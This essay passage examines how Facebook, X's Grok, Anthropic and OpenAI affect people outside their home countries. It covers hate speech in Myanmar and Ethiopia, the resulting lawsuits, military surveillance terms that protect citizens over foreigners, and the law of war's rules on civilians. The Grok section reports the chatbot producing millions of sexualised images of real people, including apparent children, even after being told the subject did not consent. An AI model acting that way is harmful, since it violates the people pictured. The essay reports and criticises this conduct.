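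Meta also said that every six months it reviewed which countries faced the greatest risk of offline violence. The documents suggest that this review identified the right places. The company recognised the danger to people in Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan, which were among the countries at highest risk, but it had not paid for misinformation classifiers in any of them.

### Ethiopia

War broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, two years after Facebook promised to do better in Myanmar. In 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, outside his home in Bahir Dar. His son Abrham says that Facebook posts had given his father's address and called for his murder, and that the company ignored repeated requests to remove them. *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026), originally a Guardian article, reports his claim that Facebook's algorithm had promoted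 those posts for weeks.

A 2022 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Observer found that Facebook let users post incitement even though it knew this was inflaming tensions in Tigray, according to Africanews' *Court allows case of promoting Ethiopia violence against Facebook to proceed* (2025). No court has decided whether the posts contributed to the professor's death.

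In November 2021, Meta defended its moderation in Ethiopia, saying it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya and had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech there in six months. It also said that fewer than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook. Such low use limits how much Facebook could have contributed to the war, but it also means that most of the people a post might endanger could not see or report it.

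The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's safeguards in 2022 by submitting advertisements containing real examples of hate speech. Facebook approved all eight in Burmese and all twelve in Amharic, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. The sample was small, and Facebook reviews advertisements differently from ordinary posts. Still, Facebook approved the Burmese advertisements more than three years after it had hired its 99 reviewers.

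### Meta's changes since January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It kept the programme in other countries for the time being. It relaxed its rules on hateful conduct worldwide, and said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and very serious violations. For lesser violations, it would usually wait for someone to report a post before acting.

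Meta's reason was that it had been removing too many harmless posts. Such removals are harmful too, and can affect people abroad. Automated filters often remove posts in which journalists and activists quote a threat to condemn it. But relying on user reports works badly where most potential victims don't use the platform, as in Ethiopia.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, wrote in April 2025 that the company had announced the changes hastily. The Board found no public information on whether Meta had first assessed the effects on human rights, and it called on the company to examine the consequences in countries in crisis. Meta reported the following month that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half, but this figure did not measure how the new rules were working for people in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

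### The American lawsuit

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California on behalf of a larger group, seeking at least $150 billion and arguing that Facebook was a defective product. A district court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. In April 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Nelson (2026) wrote in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what other people post.

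The women had asked the court to apply Myanmar's law on this point. Under California's rules, judges compare the strength of each government's interest in having its own law applied. The court called Myanmar's interest in protecting its people "real" but found too little sign of it in the country's legislation. The women's own expert knew of no case in Myanmar about a social media company. By this reasoning, a government's silence is evidence of its priorities, but the authorities in Myanmar were persecuting the Rohingya and had little reason to pass a law that would help them sue.

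The court then held, as its earlier decisions required, that recommending posts is part of publishing them. It found no plausible allegation that Facebook's algorithm treated hatred of the Rohingya differently from other popular content. All three judges wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, argued that a recommendation is a message from the company itself.

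Because the case ended at an early stage, the court assumed that the women's factual claims were true and never tested them. It also did not decide whether Meta could be liable for having no reporting menu in Burmese. In 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter over its reporting system, but the Rohingya women's lawyers barely argued the point, so they lost the chance to rely on it.

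The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request. The court's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, does not list the case among those the full court had agreed to hear.

Section 230 applies regardless of a plaintiff's nationality, and Americans have lost similar cases, including one about a dating app that matched a child with adult men. But Americans can also get help from elected officials. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by American states that it had designed addictive products that harmed children. Amnesty International's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement should be a turning point* (2026) counts 47 states and notes that Meta denied all the allegations. The amounts listed in Clyde & Co's *Meta’s Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement*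 (2026) add up to about $16.8 billion, of which $5 billion depends on later conditions.

The states relied on consumer protection and children's privacy laws, so the two cases are legally quite different. Even so, Meta agreed to a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, among other changes. The settlement shows how much a government can obtain for its own residents, whereas nobody with comparable power was suing for the Rohingya.

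### The Kenyan lawsuits

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher who had received death threats on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group. They chose Kenya because Facebook's moderation centre for the region was in Nairobi. They want the company to hire enough moderators who speak the right languages, stop promoting violent posts and pay into a fund for victims. Published figures for the fund range from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion.

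Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement* quotes the ruling's reference to observing human rights in a "borderless digital community". The court sent the case to the Chief Justice, who has to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, as Amnesty International USA reported. By late August 2026 no court had heard the substance of the claim.

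Moderators brought two other cases against Meta in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, who worked for Meta's contractor Sama, sued both companies in 2022 over pay, mental health care and alleged human trafficking, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. After Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre in January 2023, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. In that case a judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they worked with its software. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that both cases could proceed. A judge was due to rule on them in February 2026 but postponed the decision, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*.

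The Kenyan courts have decided that Meta can be sued, but they have not found that it owed the professor or his son a duty. That is still more than the Rohingya have won in California. If the plaintiffs win damages, they may have to collect them abroad, where Meta has its main assets. An order to change how Facebook works in Kenya could be easier to enforce, because Meta earns advertising money there and the government could block the service.

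### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

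The victims' exposure depended little on whether they used Grok. Many had X accounts but had never used the chatbot, and anyone could upload a photograph of a person who had no account.

Governments acted within days. India's technology ministry ordered X to deal with the images at the start of January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines soon did the same. All three restored it after the company made commitments. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

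X first let only paying subscribers request images in public replies. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where doing so was illegal, so part of the protection depended on local law.

A block of this kind normally depends on where the user is, although the harm falls on the person in the picture. If making the image is illegal in Britain but legal in a second country, the block stops users in Britain, whoever is pictured. A user in the second country can still make an image of a woman in Britain, because her own country's law protects her only from users in Britain. A worldwide block on sexualised images of real people would avoid this and would barely hinder anyone with a legitimate purpose.

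The restrictions also worked poorly at first. In tests Reuters published in early February, nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves or colleagues. In the first round, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, sometimes after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent.

### What carries over to AI models

Facebook took years to respond to warnings about Myanmar, while X changed Grok within about three weeks. One likely reason is that the Grok images were public, so journalists and regulators could see and count them. Most conversations with AI models are private. Activists in Myanmar could collect hateful posts and take them to California, but nobody outside the developer could do the same if a chatbot was helping people write threats in Burmese. The developer would have to find the pattern itself, using staff who understood Burmese or software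 that could reliably process it.

The language problem is at least as serious for AI models, because developers test them in so few languages. It may be easier to solve, because current models handle far more languages than Facebook's 2017 software did, and a developer can use one model to screen another's conversations. But automated graders also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so a company that relied only on them could repeat the rainbow error. Developers can't monitor conversations at all when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

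The comparison with Facebook is weakest on amplification. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader and reaches other people only if that reader passes it on. In the ranking model above, a single post reached 63,000 people because Facebook kept showing it to more users. A developer whose chatbot wrote the same post would have produced the text but not distributed it, and so would be less responsible for its spread than Facebook was.

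Someone could also use a model to reach the same 63,000 people without a ranking system, by writing 1,000 versions of a rumour, each in the dialect of a particular district and for a group of 63. Moderators would have to find each version separately. Grok both made the images and posted them on a network under the same owner. Developers that add public feeds to their chatbots, or train them to keep people talking for longer, will recreate some of Facebook's incentives.

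AI developers may have less legal protection than Meta did. The appeals court protected Meta because other people had written the posts and Facebook had given them something like a blank text box. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer would find that defence much harder to use. A plaintiff from Myanmar might get further in an American court against a model's developer than the Rohingya did against Meta, although she would still have to prove that the model's words led to her injury.

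She would also need a way to complain before the injury happened. Reporting systems are usually designed for users, who can press a button under an answer or a post. The professor in Bahir Dar needed someone at Facebook to read a complaint about other people's posts and act on it quickly. An AI developer could offer a complaint form that works without an account, in the languages of the countries where it sells its model, and could hire people before the launch to answer the complaints.

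## Surveillance limits that protect citizens and not foreigners

Facebook failed people in Myanmar partly because it didn't read what its users wrote, but excessive government surveillance can also harm people abroad. In early 2026, Anthropic lost its contracts with the American military, partly because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The company did not ask for the same limit on surveillance of anyone else.

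### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered.

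In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, including one on mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

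The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson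 wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its work for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

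Neither court had to decide whom the government may watch. Judge Lin's reasoning about retaliation would presumably also protect a company that refused to help with mass surveillance of Kenyans, but Anthropic had not set that limit.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The original text, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* noted that this ban would not have covered location, browsing or financial data bought from brokers.

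After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an addition on 2 March. It provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and covers data the government buys. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This may protect foreigners more than anything else in the deal, because the NSA does much of America's electronic spying abroad. A later contract could remove that protection without changing the clause about Americans.

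These terms are narrower than the principle against mass surveillance in OpenAI's own Model Spec, which covers foreigners too. An army unit that ran a model on the phone records of an entire foreign city would violate that principle but apparently not the March clause.

### Who is on which side of the line

In American surveillance law, a "US person" is mainly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, anywhere in the world. "Nationals" are citizens plus a small group, mostly people born in American Samoa, who owe allegiance to the United States but are not citizens. "Domestic" refers to a place. The table compares how four people are treated under the companies' terms and under Section 702, the main American law on collecting foreigners' messages.

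| Person | May the government target them under Section 702? | Anthropic's ban on "mass domestic surveillance" | OpenAI's March clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American in Ohio | No | Protected | Protected |
| An American in Nairobi | No | Unclear | Probably protected |
| A Kenyan student in Boston | No, while she is there | Probably protected | Not protected |
| A Kenyan in Nairobi | Yes | Not protected | Not protected |

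The companies' entries are uncertain because both companies mix the two tests. Amodei wrote of "domestic" surveillance, but Anthropic told the courts that it objected to surveillance of "Americans". OpenAI's clause first addresses domestic surveillance, then rules out deliberate tracking of US persons without mentioning where they are. The Kenyan student is not a US person, so she must rely on other terms of the contract, such as the promise to follow the Constitution.

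Wittes (2026), in *Thinking About Anthropic's Red Lines*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but observed that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Cameras that check the face of everyone approaching the Pentagon against images of terrorists conduct a kind of mass surveillance, and they are legal. He suggested that Anthropic ban only the covert bulk collection of data on Americans and let Claude analyse data the government already has.

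That would be clearer, but it would leave out much of what worried Amodei. The government can collect records without AI and needs AI mainly to make sense of them.

### What American law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant while he was in custody in California. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, read "the people" as those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection with it. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the government was holding the man to American law while exempting itself from the Constitution.

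The Kenyan student probably has enough of a connection, because she lives in Boston. Her parents in Nairobi do not.

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 and added Section 702 in 2008. Under Section 702, the government can compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures each year, but not the individual targets. To target an American in Nairobi, the government needs an individual order from that court.

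The government does not have to suspect a foreign target of anything. It needs only to be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information that "relates to" the conduct of American foreign affairs. A Kenyan trade official, or a journalist who interviews her, could therefore be a lawful target. Information about a US person qualifies only if it is "necessary" to the conduct of those affairs.

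McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the law allows collection to continue until the court's current yearly approval runs out. Much of the opposition to the programme concerned Americans. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, stressed that it routinely sweeps in their emails, messages and calls with people abroad.

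Other foreign surveillance takes place under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order covers much of the agencies' overseas collection, including bulk collection, and no court approves this collection in advance. The order restricts collection about Americans too, so Wittes concluded that Anthropic could not fix its definition simply by allowing Section 702 and ruling out the executive order.

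### Safeguards for foreigners in Executive Order 14086

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, does give foreigners some protection from American surveillance. It requires signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, to be necessary for a recognised intelligence priority and proportionate to it. Agencies may pursue 12 listed objectives, such as tracking foreign armies and terrorists, and may not spy to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. They may collect data in bulk only when targeted collection would be insufficient, and for fewer purposes. They must also apply the same retention limits to foreigners' data as to comparable data about Americans.

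Biden issued the order because of pressure from Europe. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice had struck down an agreement that thousands of companies relied on to send personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. The new order created one. A complaint goes first to an official in the intelligence community and then, on appeal, to a Data Protection Review Court inside the executive branch.

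The remedy is open only to people from countries that the attorney general has designated, which are the members of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. A Kenyan therefore cannot complain. A German can, but she will be told only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, so she will never find out whether anyone spied on her.

The order's future is also uncertain. It appears to remain in force, but the president can change it without Congress and add objectives in secret. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review the complaints system. The removals left the board without a quorum. The EU's General Court upheld the new data agreement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

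OpenAI's contract may not preserve the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 if a president withdraws them. The company says the contract locks in the surveillance laws it names as they stand today, even if the government later weakens them. The published clause names the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, but not Executive Order 14086. The general promise to follow applicable law covers that order while it remains in force. The company could add the order to the clause in a single line.

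### Why a government might treat its own people differently

A government can jail, tax and silence the people who live under it. In the 1960s, the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones, bugged his hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. A Senate committee exposed these and other abuses in the mid-1970s, and FISA was part of Congress's response. If officials can watch every opposition politician, journalist and judge, voters may lose the means to replace those officials. The laws that protect foreigners would not last long under a government that voters could not replace.

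An American agency that reads a Danish dentist's email has much less power over her than it has over an American. It cannot arrest her at home or take her licence, and her own elected government can object on her behalf. States also have fewer alternatives to spying when they need information from abroad. A detective in Ohio can ask a judge for a warrant, but a Russian court won't help an American agency learn what a Russian general is planning.

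ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic in court with a brief about the dangers of applying AI to the large amounts of data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect. Those dangers justify strict limits at home, but the limits should depend on how much power the government has over a person, which is determined more by where she lives than by her passport. The American government can detain and deport a Kenyan student in Boston far more easily than it can punish an American in Nairobi. OpenAI's March clause leaves out that student and many other immigrants, who are among the people most exposed to the state and cannot vote. Wittes acknowledged that even a better-drafted red line in a military contract would not stop the immigration agency ICE from using Claude to find migrants. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to refuse to work for ICE, with which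 it reportedly has no contracts.

The argument shows only that surveillance at home carries an additional danger, not that mass surveillance of foreigners is acceptable. A government has a good reason to read a foreign general's messages and a much weaker one to profile everyone in his city. Amodei endorsed only "lawful" foreign intelligence, but American law sets few limits on surveillance of the city's residents.

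His point that the law has not caught up with AI applies to foreigners as well. Until recently, they were protected mainly by a shortage of analysts and translators. As an invented example, if an agency collects 100 messages a day from each of 300,000 people, it has 30 million messages a day to read. That would take 30,000 analysts reading 1,000 messages each. A model that costs a tenth of a cent per message could do it for $30,000 a day. Agencies that once had to choose which foreigners' messages to read may soon not have to.

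### Force, votes and shared data

States sometimes use force against foreigners with fewer checks than they face at home. An American suspect in Ohio can have a lawyer and a trial, but a suspect in Yemen may be killed by a missile before he knows he is under suspicion. In 2014, Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom and when. He added that the government did not use the records of Americans' calls then in dispute for this purpose.

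This objection defeats the claim that foreign surveillance is harmless because the watching state has no power over the people it watches. It matters most where American forces or their partners are fighting, since an error in a profile could lead to a mistaken strike, which is a matter for the law of war. It matters less in a country at peace, such as Denmark. But agencies can also pass what they learn to a foreigner's own government, and local police in an allied autocracy might then arrest a dissident based on American intelligence.

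Foreigners also cannot vote for the officials who decide whether to watch them. In April 2024, an amendment that would generally have required a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. It would not have helped foreigners. The backlash that led OpenAI to change its terms was also about spying on Americans.

Foreigners have weak safeguards because they cannot vote, but that does not prove they should have the same safeguards as citizens. Their own governments can bargain for them, as the EU did before Biden signed his order. Bargaining works for a large trading bloc whose data American companies need. Kenya has far less leverage, so relying on bargaining leaves the people with the weakest governments exposed.

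Another problem is that every citizen is a foreigner to other states. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence under an arrangement known as the Five Eyes. If Britain and the United States may each watch the other's citizens, and they share everything they collect, each government can learn about its own people without spying on them itself.

Executive Order 12333 bars American intelligence agencies from asking anyone else to do what the order forbids them to do. The ban does not cover data that an ally offers unprompted, and outsiders can rarely tell whether an agency asked for it. In 2015, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving NSA data had been unlawful until late 2014 because the government had kept the safeguards secret. There is little public evidence that the allies routinely swap data to evade domestic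 law. But the possibility gives Americans a selfish reason to want limits on foreign surveillance, because a clause in OpenAI's contract does not bind a British agency using another company's model.

### Whether privacy rights reach people abroad

Many human rights lawyers reject American law's premise that foreigners abroad have little or no right to privacy against the United States. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. Under Article 2, each state must respect and ensure the covenant's rights for all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction".

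The American government reads "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions. Under this reading, someone in Nairobi has no rights against the United States under the covenant because they are outside American territory. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950, Eleanor Roosevelt, representing the United States, pressed for the reference to territory because her government did not want to have to guarantee these rights in countries it was occupying, such as Germany and Japan.

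The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that a state must respect the rights of anyone within its power or effective control, even abroad. In a 1981 case about a man whom Uruguayan agents had kidnapped in Argentina, the committee said it would be unconscionable to let a state do abroad what it may not do at home. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, concluded in a 2010 memorandum that the American view, which limits the covenant to a state's own territory, was not the best reading, but the government kept it. In 2014 the committee told the United States that its surveillance should comply with the covenant regardless of the nationality or location of the people being monitored.

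Roosevelt worried about the duty to "ensure" rights, which can require courts, police and laws that a state cannot provide in another country. A duty to "respect" rights requires only that the state not violate them, which it can do anywhere. This distinction answers much of the American argument, but it leaves a problem about control, because an agency that secretly copies a woman's email does not control her the way kidnappers control a prisoner.

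In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the right to private life of two people living abroad. Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin, and both suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications in bulk. The British government argued that it owed them nothing under the European Convention on Human Rights because they had never been within its jurisdiction. The court rejected this argument because the interference with their privacy happened in Britain, where British agencies intercepted, searched and used the messages. Similarly, if police search a house in London while its owner is in Florida, they invade her privacy in London.

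In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled that emails collected under Section 702 could be used against Mohamed Mohamud, an American convicted of plotting a bombing in Oregon. It held that the deciding factor is the foreign target's location, even if the government obtains the data inside the United States.

Under the European approach, Britain would owe a Kenyan protection when a model in a British data centre examines her messages, because the examination happens in Britain. OpenAI's Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, and if those servers are in the United States, the same reasoning would cover foreigners whose messages the model reads. But the European ruling does not bind the United States. It also does not settle whether a state owes protection when its agency hacks a phone in Nairobi and analyses the contents there.

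Germany's experience suggests that a country can give foreigners privacy rights and still spy abroad, which some officials fear would be impossible. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of telecommunications even when it watches foreigners abroad. The following year, parliament rewrote the law to add more oversight and special protection for journalists' sources. Foreigners gained some protection, though less than Germans have, and the service still collects foreign intelligence.

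A developer could write a similar term into a defence contract without waiting for a court. The term could let the military use a model on the communications of people with a documented link to an intelligence target, but prohibit it from profiling whole populations, whatever their nationality. The military would lose some chances to find suspects nobody had thought to look for. The developer could also allow an exception for an imminent attack, as long as someone outside the unit using the model had to approve its use.

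## How the law of war counts foreign civilians

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how armies fight. It protects civilians from attack whatever their nationality, whereas American surveillance law gives a person in Ohio far more protection than a person in Iran. The main rules on attacks in war are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I.

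### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the sides in a war must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A barracks normally qualifies, but a school doesn't unless an army is using it. If an attacker is in doubt about a school, they must presume that it isn't being used that way.

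Civilians are, roughly, everyone outside the armed forces. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A person's citizenship, opinions and relatives don't affect this status or protection. An Iranian shopkeeper and an American visiting her shop count equally when an American officer considers bombing the street.

An attack on a military objective can kill civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule lawyers call proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

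Unlike a cost-benefit analysis, the proportionality rule limits which benefits count. An official considering the release of an AI model can weigh any gain at home against deaths abroad. A commander may count the loss of an enemy radar as a benefit, but not cheaper oil or a rise in the president's popularity. The rule also doesn't allow commanders to give foreign civilians less weight.

But the treaty doesn't define "excessive", and there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against the destruction of a radar. A commander who cares little about foreigners might accept fifty deaths where a colleague would accept only five, and neither has to mention nationality. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. That standard rules out extreme judgments but still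 allows commanders to reach very different ones.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, and must usually warn civilians of attacks that may affect them. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that greater danger to civilians generally calls for greater care.

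According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, 174 states are parties to the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran, which went to war in February 2026, are not parties, and neither are India, Pakistan and Turkey. A rule in the treaty binds these countries only if it is also customary law, meaning states generally follow it and accept it as a legal duty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the rules on attacks also exist as customary law, including for wars against armed groups. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches humanitarian law, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty to take precautions. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as binding but disputes some details. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected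 unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

### One judgment, step by step

Suppose an army believes that a workshop in a foreign town holds 40 rockets and that the enemy will fire them at dawn. A family lives next door. The numbers in this example are invented.

The planners must first establish that the workshop is a military objective. An AI system that analyses drone images reports that the crates inside hold rockets, and a second source should confirm this finding. The planners then estimate the military advantage, which is the removal of 40 rockets.

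Next they estimate who else is there. A system that tracks phones finds three in the house overnight, so they assume three residents. A large bomb on the workshop would give each person in the house a 70% chance of dying:

3 × 0.7 = 2.1 expected deaths

Before comparing that number with the advantage, they have to look for a less harmful way to destroy the rockets. A smaller bomb might do it with a 10% chance of killing each neighbour, which cuts the expected deaths to 0.3. If the army has such a bomb available, Article 57 requires using it. Waiting until the family goes out wouldn't work, because the enemy would have fired the rockets by then.

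If only the large bomb is available, the commander has to decide whether 2.1 deaths are excessive for 40 rockets. Many would say no and approve the strike. Someone must then keep watching the house and call off the attack if a crowd of guests arrives.

AI supplied three of the inputs to this decision, and an error in any of them can undermine it.

| Input from an AI system | Possible error | Effect on the judgment |
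|---|---|---|
| Identity: the crates hold rockets | They hold irrigation pipes | The strike brings no military advantage, so nothing justifies a single death |
| Location: the workshop's coordinates | They are the coordinates of the house | The bomb hits the family directly and may leave the rockets intact |
| Civilian count: three residents | Three adults and six children without phones | Expected deaths are 6.3, three times the estimate |

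The children are clearly non-users, because the system misses them for not owning a phone. An error about the target's identity is worse, because careful work on the later steps can't correct it. The commander is then weighing real deaths against a military advantage that doesn't exist. A system may also give a 90% confidence score for the rockets. The treaty sets no minimum percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack.

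### Soldiers' lives and foreign civilians' lives

The planners could send scouts to learn how many people live in the house, but a scout might die. The duty to do everything "feasible" doesn't settle whether they must send them. Most states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Australia and New Zealand declared when they joined the treaty that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces.

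In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin ranked the people a state should protect when it fights terrorists. Its own citizens come first, then foreign civilians under its effective control, then its soldiers, then foreign civilians outside its control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. They also argued that when terrorists operate among civilians in a place the state doesn't control, the terrorists are responsible for the danger. They still required the state to try to spare those civilians, for example by warning them.

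Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009, after a war in Gaza. They argued that wars stay limited only if both sides distinguish clearly between combatants and everyone else, and that putting soldiers' safety above enemy civilians' lives weakens that distinction. In their view, soldiers should bear some of the risk because they carry the weapons that create the danger. They imagined that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, and argued that the army should take the same care whether the people caught inside were Israelis, foreign volunteers or villagers brought from Lebanon.

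Kasher and Yadlin answered that a state owes its soldiers the same protection as its other citizens, and may not sacrifice them to shield civilians who live near the enemy. This is a serious objection in the case of conscripts, who did not choose to be there. But Walzer doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he set the limit roughly at the point where more risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. His example is British soldiers in the First World War who shouted into cellars before throwing in grenades, in case a family was hiding there. They took a risk by doing so, because a German soldier in the cellar could have used the warning to shoot first.

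Kasher and Yadlin's ranking favours citizens more than the control test makes it appear. Israeli hostages in a captured kibbutz are outside the state's effective control, yet they stay at the top because they are citizens. Lebanese villagers in the same rooms would rank at the bottom. Miller and Pogge disagree about much else, but both accept a strong duty not to harm outsiders, and here the army would kill the villagers with its own bomb. Their principles therefore support Margalit and Walzer, at least until the risk to soldiers becomes severe.

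The American public may value its own soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a 2017 article by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reported a survey experiment about a hypothetical war. A clear majority of Americans would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers, or 100 civilians for each soldier. Some respondents may have wanted to punish Iran or support the president, so the ratio isn't a precise measure of how they value lives.

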